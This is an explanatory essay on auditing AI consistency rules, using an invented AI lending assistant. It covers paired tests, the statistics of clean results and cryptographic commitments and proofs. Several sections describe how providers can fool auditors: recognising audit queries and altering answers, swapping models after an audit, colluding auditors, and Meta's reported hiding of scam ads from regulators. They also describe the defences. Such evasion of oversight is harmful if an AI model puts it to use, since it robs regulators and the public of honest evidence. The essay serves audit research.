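# Whether outsiders can verify consistency checks on AI behaviour

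## Consistency rules and what it takes to check one from outside

A consistency rule specifies how an AI system's answers must be related when its inputs are related in a given way. For example, a rule might require a lending system to make the same recommendation on two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Such rules interest regulators, journalists and researchers because a person can test one without knowing which applicants deserve a loan or seeing how the system works. Outsiders normally know far less about the system than its provider, the organisation that runs it and answers for it, but to test the rule they only need to submit both applications and compare the answers. Difficulties arise when the provider disputes the result, or when it publishes a clean result of its own and asks the public to accept it.

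### The form of a rule

A general formulation comes from Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They wanted a way to evaluate models that may outperform the people checking them, so that no person can say what the right answer is. A rule in their sense has two parts, both of which a person can check: a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the answers. A model f obeys the rule if, for all inputs x₁, x₂ and so on,

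P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In the lending example, P holds when two applications match in everything but the name, and Q holds when the two recommendations are the same. A breach is a set of inputs and answers for which P holds and Q fails.

Because the rule covers all inputs, a single breach refutes the claim that a model obeys it, but no number of passes on individual inputs proves the claim. Fluri and colleagues note that such a proof is hard to give for most properties. A breach also doesn't show which answer is wrong. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage has made a mistake, but either number could be the wrong one.

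The simplest kind of rule is invariance, which requires the answer to stay the same when the input changes in a certain way. For example, the orientation of the board does not matter in a chess position without pawns or castling, so a chess program must give the position the same value after a quarter turn. A monotonicity rule allows the answer to move in only one direction as the input changes. The forecast 100-metre world record must not be slower for a later year than for an earlier one, and adding a felony to a defendant's record must not turn a refusal of bail into a grant. Other rules require forecasts to obey the laws of probability. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten of these. The most basic requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 1, so a forecaster breaks it by giving 0.5 to Trump's election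 and 0.7 to the election of someone else.

Rules on the equal treatment of groups compare averages. One common measure, used in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), is the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The rule caps this gap, so no single pair of answers can breach it. Rules on stability over time compare a system's answers at two dates. For example, the same application must get the same recommendation in March and in June, unless the provider has announced a change. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) advises teams to rerun their tests whenever the model or its instructions change and to watch whether the failure rate drifts. Finally, a provider may announce a policy, such as refusing every applicant whose debts exceed 40% of income. The rule then requires that one policy to decide every case, a property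 that computer scientists call procedural regularity.

A breach proves different things under different rules. Correct answers must satisfy the chess, sprinting and probability rules, so answers that break one of them cannot all be correct. A rule about names, a ceiling on a gap between groups or an announced lending policy rests on somebody's decision about how to treat people. A breach shows that the system departs from that decision, but not whether either recommendation was sound. Fluri and colleagues observe that most fairness measures likewise test for invariance across people or populations, whether or not the predictions are right. For rules about treatment, the meaning of a breach therefore depends a good deal on who wrote the rule and how precisely they worded it.

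### Testing without an answer key

Software engineers had to test programs without an answer key long before language models existed. They call any means of telling whether a program's output is correct a test oracle, and many programs have no practical one. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed building new tests out of old ones instead. For example, if a program looks for the shortest route between two points on a large map of two-way roads, nobody can easily tell whether the route it returns is the shortest. But the shortest route back must be equally long, and if the returned route passes through an intermediate point, the shortest distances of the two legs must add up to the total. In one of their examples, a faulty program returns a plausible distance of 34, and asking for the reverse route and then for the two legs separately exposes the fault.

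Fluri and colleagues describe their checks as an instance of this method. Terragni explains that its appeal is largely economic, because an engineer writes the relation once and a program can then generate as many pairs of inputs as the budget allows, without anyone labelling the right answers.

A system can pass a consistency check and still be wrong. *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) points out that metamorphic testing will miss an error if a program's first output is wrong and the later outputs vary from it in the expected way. A lending assistant that refuses everybody or approves everybody passes the name test perfectly. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question never breaks the negation rule.

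Paleka and colleagues have evidence on how closely consistency and accuracy are related in practice. Across the forecasters they tested, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, with correlations above 0.9 for some rules. The researchers then built a forecaster that adjusts its own answers until they fit chosen rules. It did better on those rules but not on rules they had held back, and its forecasts became no more accurate. An outsider may therefore learn something from a good consistency score about a system that nobody has tuned to the test, but rather less about a system whose provider knew the rule in advance.

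### Access, and three words that people confuse

Since P concerns only inputs and Q only answers, anyone who can send inputs and read outputs can test a consistency rule. Auditors call this black-box access. White-box access lets them inspect the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, or its activations, the intermediate values it computes before answering. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, also count the ability to retrain the model as part of full white-box access. They call partial access to the model's internals grey-box access, and they add a category for information beyond the model itself, such as documentation, training data and the provider's internal test results. Goyal and colleagues divide access into increasing levels. The auditor sees only the output at the first level, the raw scores behind it at the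 second, and then the model's internal layers one at a time, starting from the output end.

Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue for black-box access as the minimum because it gives direct evidence of what the system does, works with any underlying technology, and allows testing before release. They concede that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thinks of, and that an auditor with only black-box access cannot study a model separately from the filters around it. Companies resist deeper access, citing trade secrets and privacy. The disagreement is narrower for consistency rules, because black-box access is enough to find a breach. The open question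 is what else an auditor needs to find rare breaches and to defend a finding if it is challenged.

A claim is verifiable if an outsider can confirm it without taking the provider's word. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely, which allows for degrees of certainty short of proof.

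Auditability consists of the features of a system and its provider that make checking possible, such as access, logs, documentation and traceable data. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes it from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which makes a system's decisions understandable to people. A system that nobody can explain may still be auditable if its provider keeps good records and gives outsiders access.

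*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, a regulator or a journalist. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the idea to AI, with bank lending among its examples, and adds that sanctions are meant to get the system changed.

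A finding can have one of these qualities and lack the others. For example, a journalist may prove a breach beyond reasonable doubt when the provider has no duty to explain it, or a provider may keep impeccable logs that no regulator ever asks to see. Brundage and colleagues say that being able to verify developers' claims would not be enough on its own, and that oversight bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

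### An invented lender

In an invented example, a lender uses an AI assistant that reads loan applications and recommends approval or refusal, and the lender has announced that names play no part. An auditor independent of the lender writes 400 pairs of applications, identical within each pair except that one has a name common in one ethnic group and the other a name common in another. The design copies an older method for detecting discrimination, which Kun describes: two testers who differ only in a trait such as ethnicity approach the same landlord, and researchers compare how they are treated over many visits. The assistant makes different recommendations within 12 of the 400 pairs, or 3%.

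The lender can first deny that the pairs were equivalent. The auditor may have changed the name on the form but left the old one in the email address, so the assistant saw the kind of mismatch that fraud checks look for. A paraphrase or misspelling that a tester meant to be harmless may change the meaning, as Terragni warns, and two answers can differ in wording while both remain acceptable. For example, it may be unclear whether "approve" and "approve on proof of income" count as different answers. The auditor's best protection against false alarms (reported breaches that turn out not to be faults) is to publish the pairs and define in advance what counts as the same application and the same answer.

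An apparent breach can also be defended as chance, because many AI systems choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Paleka and colleagues allow for this in forecasting, since nobody should discard an election model for giving a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. They count an inconsistency as a breach only if it is at least as large as giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning.

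The lender's auditor needs a different comparison, and can get it by submitting another 400 applications twice each with nothing changed. If 10 of these identical pairs also receive split recommendations, the 12 splits in the main test are almost no evidence that names affect the recommendations. If none of the identical pairs split, the 12 splits are hard to attribute to chance, because if names made no difference, all 12 would fall among the name-changed pairs only about once in 4,500 trials.

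The 12 breaches of the name rule can also leave a noticeable gap between the groups or none, depending on which group is favoured in each split. If each group is favoured six times, neither does worse on average, though names may still have decided individual cases. If one group is favoured in 11 of the 12, its approval rate is 2.5 percentage points higher, and 12 tosses of a fair coin would produce a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 0.6% of the time.

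The strength of evidence required depends on the law as much as on statistics. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test whose starting assumption serves as a legal presumption. The auditor has to rule out chance if the law presumes that the lender complies, but the burden falls on the lender if the law presumes the opposite. A lender that blames randomness also invites other objections. Fluri and colleagues say that a model which often contradicts itself through randomness alone shouldn't be trusted with high-stakes decisions, and an applicant whose loan depended on a random draw has a grievance, though not one about discrimination.

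Better pairs and more queries will answer both objections, but they do much less to answer the claim that the auditor tested the wrong version. The auditor reached the assistant through an endpoint, the network address at which the lender serves it. The lender may reply that its branches use another configuration, with different instructions, filters or settings around the same model, or that it replaced the tested version last week. The reply could well be true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says AI systems change so often that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. The lender holds the records that would settle the matter.

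The lender may also object that the test does not resemble real use. The auditor wrote mostly borderline applications because a name can tip only a close decision, whereas most customers are easy to approve or refuse. A rate of 3% in the audit set, the inputs chosen for the check, could therefore correspond to a far lower rate among customers. This is a fair point about the amount of harm, but it is a poor defence of a promise that names play no part, because a single genuine breach contradicts that promise. Artificial tests can also understate a problem. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the test cases can adjust a model's outputs on them and leave the underlying flaw in place.

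### When the provider reports no breaches

Suppose the lender runs the test itself and announces that all 400 pairs received matching recommendations. An auditor who finds a breach can publish the two applications and the two answers, and anyone with access can try them again. Nobody can show the absence of breaches in this way. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) notes that, for software in general, finding no violation does not ensure that a program is free of faults. Even if the lender reports its figures honestly and drew the pairs at random from its real applications, zero breaches in 400 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, that would mean as many as 750 in which another name would have changed the outcome.

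The outsider also has to decide whether the lender reported the figures honestly. The lender chose the pairs, and might have run several sets and published the one with the fewest inconsistencies. It might also have sent only one application from each pair to the assistant and reported that answer for both. Every published pair would then agree, and the results would look like those of an honest test. Goyal and colleagues study this kind of manipulation, in which a developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Brundage and colleagues think third parties are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries.

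An outsider who wants more than the lender's word therefore has to choose the pairs, submit them without the lender recognising the test, and get some assurance that the assistant answering is the one customers use.

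## What theory says an outsider can prove from a system's answers

An auditor can disprove a claim of consistency with a single violation, but even a simple system has too many possible inputs to prove one by checking them all. A loan form with 20 fields and ten possible entries in each allows 10²⁰ different applications, which would take about three million years to check at a million per second. Passing a smaller set of checks does not prove consistency, because another system could give the same answers on those checks and break the rule on some other input. Access to the system's internals does not remove the difficulty either. Fluri and colleagues point out that one much-studied kind of invariance, in which small malicious changes to an input must not change the answer, is NP-hard to verify, so no known method stays fast in every case as models grow.

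An auditor who finds nothing wrong can therefore make only a statistical claim about how often the system breaks the rule.

### How much a clean test establishes

Suppose an auditor draws 300 pairs of applications at random and finds no breach. If the assistant broke the rule on 1% of such pairs, it would pass all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the breach rate is no more than about 1%, meaning that a system with a higher rate would pass such a test less than one time in 20. For any test that finds no breaches, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs, which gives the 0.75% mentioned earlier for the lender's 400.

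By the same arithmetic, a test of 300 pairs has only about a 3% chance of revealing a fault that affects one pair in 10,000. A lender with that fault and 100,000 applications a year would still treat about ten people differently because of their names. The auditor would need about 30,000 pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once.

Strong systems do have faults this rare. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program stronger than any human, on positions with only one legal move. Because the move is forced, the program should give the position the same value before and after it. The value changed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), in about 0.01% of 400,000 positions. An auditor who checked 300 of those positions would probably have found none of these cases.

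An auditor who only wants to refute the claim can do better by searching for breaches than by sampling at random. In a related chess test, on whether rotating or mirroring the board changes the valuation, Fluri and colleagues replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which keeps modifying the positions that produce the largest inconsistencies. It found up to nine times as many breaches. However, because the algorithm selects for inconsistency, its results don't show how common breaches are among ordinary positions, and an auditor who also wants to know that has to run a separate test.

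The limit of 1% applies only to pairs drawn in the same way as the test pairs, because pairs from another source may have a different breach rate. If the auditor samples from the lender's website while a fifth of customers apply through brokers, the assistant could break the rule on every broker's application and still pass. An auditor who knows how the test differs from real use can still set a looser limit. If no kind of application is more than five times as common among customers as in the test, the breach rate among customers can't be more than five times the rate in the test, so a limit of 1% becomes a limit of 5%. The auditor can't set any limit for kinds of application left out of the test.

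A provider can exploit this dependence on the sample if it learns what the auditor is checking. Meta did something similar in Japan in 2024, though with a search tool rather than an AI model, according to internal documents reviewed by Reuters (republished in Carrier Management, 2025). Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of Facebook and Instagram advertisements to judge how well the company dealt with scams. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam advertisements, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. They were soon finding fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared. The company then added the tactic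 to a playbook for other markets, including the United States and Europe.

A Meta spokesman told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the company also removed the advertisements from its platforms, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams on the platform. Meta does seem to have deleted the advertisements, but according to the documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. The regulators wanted to know about scam advertisements in general, and their searches no longer gave them a fair sample.

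### Altered answers and check questions

Meta changed what the regulators would find, but a provider that recognises an auditor's queries can return answers its system never gave. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that a provider can hide a disparity of 0.01 between two equally large groups by changing two answers out of 400. The invented lender, whose assistant gave inconsistent answers to 12 of 400 pairs, could hide every breach by changing 12 of its 800 answers.

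One way to catch this is to include check questions, for which the auditor already knows the system's true answer. For example, the auditor might have submitted the same applications through the ordinary customer interface a few days earlier. If the provider gives a different answer during the audit, and neither an update nor chance variation explains it, the auditor has evidence of tampering. This comparison is itself a consistency check, because it tests whether the same input gets the same answer whoever submits it.

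Godinot and colleagues give a formula for the chance of catching a provider in this way:

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

Here n is the number of queries in the audit set, m is the number of answers the provider alters, k is the number of check questions, and q is the probability that a check question looks like any other query, so the provider can't single it out for a truthful answer. The provider alters its answer to a given check question with probability qm/n. It escapes detection only if it alters none of the k answers, which happens with probability (1 − qm/n)ᵏ, so the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ.

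With 400 queries, 20 well-disguised check questions and q equal to 1, the auditor has about a 10% chance of detecting the changes if the provider alters two answers, and about an 88% chance if it alters 40. If the provider recognises half of the check questions, the 88% falls to 64%. For the lender that changes 12 answers out of 800, the same 20 check questions would give a 26% chance of detection.

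Adding more check questions is an inefficient way to catch small manipulations. To have a 95% chance of detecting that two of 400 answers were altered, an auditor would need to know the truth about more than 300 of them beforehand, and would then hardly need the provider's cooperation. Godinot and colleagues suggest that an auditor could also get known answers by paying people to label the inputs, but people give the answer they think is right, and an honest system with ordinary faults will sometimes disagree with them. A mismatch with an answer collected from the live service is much stronger evidence of manipulation.

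The auditor can improve these odds by applying more knowledge to all the answers at once, or by designing the audit so that a provider has to alter more of them.

### Comparing the answers with prior knowledge

In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study an auditor who has independent information about the task. They assume a worst-case provider that receives all the queries at once, knows they come from an auditor, and can answer them differently from its customers' queries. Their audit measures demographic parity, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable answers.

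The auditor first collects a set of correctly labelled examples from an independent source and keeps it private. It then sends the provider the examples without the labels. It calculates the gap between the groups from the answers and counts how often the answers disagree with the labels. If the gap is small but the disagreements exceed a threshold set in advance, the auditor concludes that the provider has tampered with the answers. A provider usually has to change some correct answers to incorrect ones to make an unfair system look fair, and the auditor can detect these changes by comparing the answers with the labels.

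Keeping the labels private is essential. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider who knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that are both fair and believable, as long as such answers exist. A well-known public dataset therefore gives the auditor no protection.

The guarantee requires two further assumptions. The honest system must agree with the labels closely enough to stay under the threshold, which rules out false accusations by assumption. The auditor must also treat every system that would stay under the threshold as equally likely, because it cannot know which kinds of system providers build. The auditor can then calculate in advance its chance of detecting a provider that makes the smallest changes needed to look fair. This chance depends on the number of queries and on how far the labels are from a fair set of answers, relative to the threshold. It is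 zero if the labels are already perfectly fair, and detection is certain if they are as far from fair as the threshold allows.

The researchers then simulated audits of between 100 and 5,000 queries on two datasets. In one, a model predicted attributes such as smiling from photographs of celebrities, and the protected trait was gender. In the other, models predicted from census records whether people in Minnesota had jobs, and the protected trait was race. The simulated provider applied standard techniques for repairing unfair models, but only to its answers to the auditor. With no detection threshold, it could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, nearly all the unfairness present.

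When the threshold was based on the accuracy of the best available model, the amount of unfairness a provider could hide depended on the task. For smiles, it fell towards zero as the number of queries grew. Smiles are easy to recognise, so competent models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict threshold. For the other photographic attribute tested and both kinds of employment model, the provider could still hide some unfairness at the largest audit sizes. Where honest models disagreed with the labels on 10% to 20% of cases, a provider could hide its altered answers among ordinary mistakes.

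Lending is probably closer to the employment task than to the smile task, since nobody can predict repayment very accurately. The method also requires the answer key that consistency rules were meant to avoid, because an auditor can't detect altered answers this way without knowing a good deal about which applicants deserve a loan.

### Hiding the audit set

An auditor who lacks such knowledge can try to keep the provider from learning which answers will be checked. Godinot and colleagues propose an "oblivious audit", in which the provider and the auditor first agree on a large set of inputs. The provider runs its system on all of them and stores the answers. The auditor then picks a smaller subset at random and fetches only those answers, using a method that hides its choice from the provider. It calculates the gap between the groups from these answers and decides whether the provider passes.

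The concealment comes from private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for fetching an entry from a database without revealing to its owner which entry it was. In the version used here, the provider arranges its answers in a grid. The auditor chooses a column and sends an encrypted list of numbers, with a one for that column and a zero for every other. The provider can multiply the grid by this list without decrypting it. The zeros cancel every column but the chosen one, and the auditor decrypts the result to read the answer. Because the list and the result stay encrypted while the provider handles them, it can't tell which column the auditor chose.

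Before the first retrieval, the provider must also send the auditor a digest, which is a short value computed from the whole grid. The auditor uses it to check that later replies come from the same grid, so the provider can't change its answers halfway through. Retrieval is fast, and took about 0.12 seconds from a one-gibibyte database in the researchers' measurements. The provider does most of the work, because it has to run its system on every candidate.

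The method assumes that a regulator can compel the provider to take part and that the candidate set resembles the inputs the system meets in use. It does not assume that the stored answers are true, because the provider knows all the candidates and can falsify any number of answers before computing the digest. The auditor therefore still needs check questions.

The benefit lies in the number of answers that a cautious provider has to falsify. If it knows the audit set, it needs at least

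(|d| − ε) × n_min

alterations, where d is the true gap, ε is the largest gap the auditor permits, and n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit set. If the audit set is hidden, Godinot and colleagues show that the provider can pass with probability at least 1 − δ by making

(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

alterations, where N_min is the size of the smaller group in the whole candidate set. The square root is a safety margin. A random audit set may show a larger gap than the candidate set as a whole, so a provider that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to push the gap well below the permitted limit.

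They applied these formulas to models trained on three datasets: credit card defaults, criminal reoffending (the COMPAS data from the United States) and hate speech on Twitter. Each candidate set was twice the size of the audit set. In every setting, the provider wanted to hide half of its true gap and aimed for an 80% chance of passing with the hidden audit set. The detection rates below are for three of the seven settings, with q = 0.8.

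| Data and protected trait | Answers altered, audit set known | Answers altered, audit set hidden | Detection with 50 check questions, known | Detection with 50 check questions, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the audit set often nearly doubles the chance of detection, but this helps little when the chance was tiny to begin with. In the hate speech data, the true gap was below one percentage point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidates, so the provider needed to change very few answers.

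Godinot and colleagues calculated these percentages, rather than observing them, by putting the numbers of alterations into the formula for check questions. By their figures, the safety margin was larger than the permitted gap in all seven settings, so no provider could have met the formula's target. They assumed that a provider would do the best it could and remove the whole gap instead of half of it, which is why the proportion of altered answers doubled.

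A bolder provider could reduce the gap in the candidate set only to the permitted limit. It would then alter the same proportion of answers as when it knew the audit set, and run about the same risk of being caught by a given number of check questions. But it would fail the audit about half the time, whereas if it knew the audit set it could ensure that the measured gap was within the limit. The researchers describe their result as showing how much a deceptive provider must falsify, but the theorem only gives a number of alterations that is enough to pass, and doesn't rule out passing with fewer.

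Godinot and colleagues designed the method for gaps between groups, and a rule about names is harder to protect. If the candidate set contains applications that differ only in the name, the provider can sort the applications to find the pairs and give both members of each pair the same answer. The auditor could instead compare average approval rates across unrelated applications, but this would not show that a name changed a particular decision, as a paired test can. In a stronger design, the provider would run its model directly on encrypted queries and have no shared candidate set to inspect, but Godinot and colleagues think this takes too much computation for most uses at present. Cryptographic proofs about the model itself are another possibility, though they require more cooperation from the provider.

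### Changes after the audit

An auditor who receives only true answers still learns only about the system as it was during the audit. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a provider that answers honestly during the audit and then replaces its model. The new model must give the same answers on the audit set, because the auditor could submit those queries again, but the provider is free to change the answers on all other inputs.

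The researchers measure the resulting uncertainty by taking every model that agrees with the recorded answers and finding the largest and smallest gap between groups that any of them could have. The distance between these two values is the part of the question that the audit left open. For a provider whose models can reproduce any pattern of answers at all, it equals

2 − (s₁ + s₀)

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of the two groups that the audit set covers. A gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so a distance of 2 means that the auditor has ruled out nothing. If the audit set covers a tenth of each group, the distance is still 1.8.

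The formula depends only on the sizes of the two shares, not on which inputs the auditor chooses, so no strategy can do better than random sampling with the same number of queries from each group. Godinot and colleagues extend this conclusion to models that can fit any audit set of reasonable size and still closely follow a chosen pattern elsewhere, as many large modern models can. In experiments on three tables of data about students, defendants and incomes, they found that the uncertainty grew with a model's capacity, its ability to fit arbitrary answers. On the two larger tables, simple linear models left little room for a change after the audit. Flexible tree-based models left a lot of room on the student and income data, but less on the defendant data.

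The extreme cases in the calculation are unrealistic, since it would make no commercial sense for a lender to use a model that, outside the audit set, approved everyone in one group and refused everyone in the other. The formula describes what the recorded answers can rule out and does not predict what providers will do. It does show that rerunning an old audit set is a weak check on a provider that kept a record of it, though it works well for detecting accidental changes. Fresh inputs at unannounced times would be more informative. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues likewise consider one-time audits inherently limited and call for continuous or adaptive ones. Godinot and colleagues hope their results will persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access.

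### Auditors who work for the provider

Fresh and varied inputs are expensive, and for tasks such as medicine or hiring they are records that their owners may not be free to share. Several hospitals or employers could instead query the same model, each with its own records, and exchange only the totals. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) examine what happens if some of these auditors secretly work for the provider. They assume that the provider answers every query honestly because it can't distinguish the audit from ordinary traffic. The colluding auditors supply false totals, which they can do without querying the model.

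The researchers tested this with a language model that guessed people's occupations from short biographies. It identified 30% of women in healthcare as nurses but only 3% of men, and the researchers also used two comparisons with smaller gaps. The audit used twenty honest auditors and declared the model fair if the final estimate of the gap was within 0.05 of zero. Without any defence, a single colluder got the model declared fair in every run for the smallest gap, 40% of runs for the middle one and 5% for the largest, while two colluders succeeded in every run.

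Discarding reports that differ greatly from the rest, or taking the median, works badly when honest auditors serve different populations, because a hospital with unusual patients will also submit unusual totals. Biswas and colleagues therefore compare each auditor with its own past. In their system, AUDITOPUS, auditors submit new totals every round, and each honest participant checks whether another auditor's latest figures fit its earlier ones. An auditor that samples at random from a fixed set of records will report fairly steady proportions, but the proportions reported by the colluders in the study shift because they keep adjusting their figures to cancel out the honest reports.

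The system calculates a suspicion score S, which is the largest deviation from the auditor's own record in standard deviations, capped at 8. It gives the new figures a weight of 1/(1 + S)², so a report three standard deviations from the record gets a sixteenth of its normal weight, and one at the cap gets 1/81. In tests with between one and 19 colluders, the attack succeeded in 97% of runs without a defence, 24% with the median, and 3% with AUDITOPUS. The model with the smallest gap remained the hardest to protect. It passed as fair in 20% of runs when 19 of the 39 auditors were colluders, because a slight shift in the estimate was enough.

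These results depend on the colluders not sharing data or plans, although they all serve the same provider, and on their changing their figures from round to round. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who stay consistent can evade defences based on past behaviour, but argue that in this setting such attackers could no longer react to the honest reports. They might not need to react if the provider already knew the true gap, because it could tell them roughly how much to distort their totals. If they then reported the same false proportions from the first round, their records would give the honest auditors no reason to doubt them.

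## Proofs a provider can give without revealing its system

Check questions and hidden audit sets make it riskier for a provider to falsify its answers, but they can't rule it out. A provider that cooperates can give stronger assurance by committing to one system before any cases arrive, then proving mathematically that each answer came from that system, without revealing how it works.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) proposed that government agencies and companies that let software make decisions about people should prove, without revealing the software, that they decided every case by the same announced rules. The paper calls this procedural regularity. Publishing the software would not prove it, because people could still doubt that the published rule had decided their own case. Publication could also help tax cheats by showing them how returns are selected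 for audit, and a lender's formula may be a trade secret.

### Committing to a rule and proving each decision

The first tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The lender feeds its decision software m and a random number ρ into a public function, and publishes the short value that comes out:

com = Commit(m; ρ)

A lender can commit to its software by publishing a value computed from the program, m, and a random number, ρ. Nobody can work out the program from this value, and nobody can feasibly find a different program and random number that produce it. If a court later orders the lender to hand over m and ρ, the court can repeat the calculation and confirm that m is the program the lender committed to when it published the value. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing what was committed when there are few possibilities. If a lender committed to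 a loan decision without one, an outsider could compute the values for "approve" and "refuse" and see which matched.

A commitment alone doesn't stop the lender from sealing gibberish in the envelope or refusing to open it. The court would then know that the lender had misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. Kroll and colleagues therefore add a zero-knowledge proof, and the full procedure has three steps:

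1. Before it takes any applications, the lender publishes a commitment A to its decision rule.
2. For each application, it publishes a commitment B to the applicant's data and a commitment C to the decision.
3. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the data in B, gives the decision in C.

Anyone can check the proof without seeing the rule, the data or the decision. If the same commitment A appears in every case, the same rule decided them all.

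To make such a proof, the lender has to translate its software into arithmetic. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) describes the usual method. The prover rewrites the computation as a long series of additions and multiplications, encodes the intermediate results in a polynomial and commits to it. The polynomial satisfies a certain equation everywhere only if the computation was correct, so the verifier tests that equation at a few points. A few points are enough because two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the verifier picks one point at random from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, a false equation of that degree passes with a probability below one in 10³².

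The same techniques can prove that a decision follows a consistency rule. Kroll and colleagues give the example of software that recomputes each decision with the applicant's gender reversed and confirms that the result is the same. The lender could do this with names. Its 400 test pairs support only a statistical claim about other applications, whereas a proof attached to every decision would show that the rule held for every real applicant, at least for the substitute names the software tried.

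To keep a decision-maker from blaming a breach on chance, Kroll and colleagues also suggest that software derive all its random choices from a single recorded number, called a seed, which the decision-maker can't choose alone. For example, the lender could combine a number it committed to earlier with one the applicant writes on the form. Anyone who has the seed can then rerun the decision exactly. If two applications that differ only in the name receive different answers with the same seed, the change of name caused the difference, although some other trivial change might have had the same effect.

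### What a valid proof leaves open

A lender that refuses everyone from certain postcodes can prove that it applies this rule consistently. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. Someone with the authority to open the commitment still has to read the rule and judge it.

The proof also can't show that the inputs were true. An applicant who receives the random number for her own data can check that the lender processed the form she sent, but the proof would be equally valid if she had lied about her income. The problem is harder in Kroll and colleagues' main example, the lottery through which the United States grants 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect favouritism, and programming errors and lax management made the initial results for the 2012 fiscal year incorrect. The State Department can't publish the list of entrants because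 entrants expect privacy. It could prove that the committed software, applied to a committed list, produced the announced winners. But it would be harder to prove that everyone on the list was a real applicant, and an official who added fictitious entries could give any places they won to favoured people.

A corrupt tax authority could choose its victims first, guess what their tax returns would contain, and then write a rule to select them. Kroll and colleagues recommend publishing the commitment long before the first decision, which makes this harder.

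### Three systems for trained models

Training produces a machine learning system's decision rule, and applying that rule once can take millions of multiplications. Researchers have built proof systems for these models, each for a different kind of claim.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit. The provider commits to its training data and finished weights, and proves that it correctly carried out each training step leading from the data to the weights. An outsider can then name any function of the data and weights, such as a test of the name rule, and the provider returns the result with a proof. One of the audits reported in the paper was a check of this general kind, measuring how a recommender system's output changes when someone alters its inputs or settings.

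ZKAudit was tested on image classifiers and a small film recommender. Estimating a film's rank among the alternatives to within one percentage point cost $10.59. Comparing 1,020 training images with a copyright holder's work cost $108, and the audit of altered inputs or settings cost $8,456 because it required proving the training twice. Anyone could check a single proof in about 10 milliseconds. The trained image classifiers lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. However, the provider has to reveal the model's architecture, and the proof does not protect against manipulated training data.

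OATH, by Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), lets a provider prove that the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions stays below a public limit. It works with any model that gives each case a score and compares it with a cut-off, as long as a method exists for proving that an output came from the model. The provider first commits to the model and proves that the gap is below the limit on data it chooses. It then serves customers as usual, except that the provider and customer sign their messages to each other, and the customer sends the auditor a commitment to the query and the answer. Later the provider proves to the auditor that the gap was also below the limit among these customers and that the answers came from the same model.

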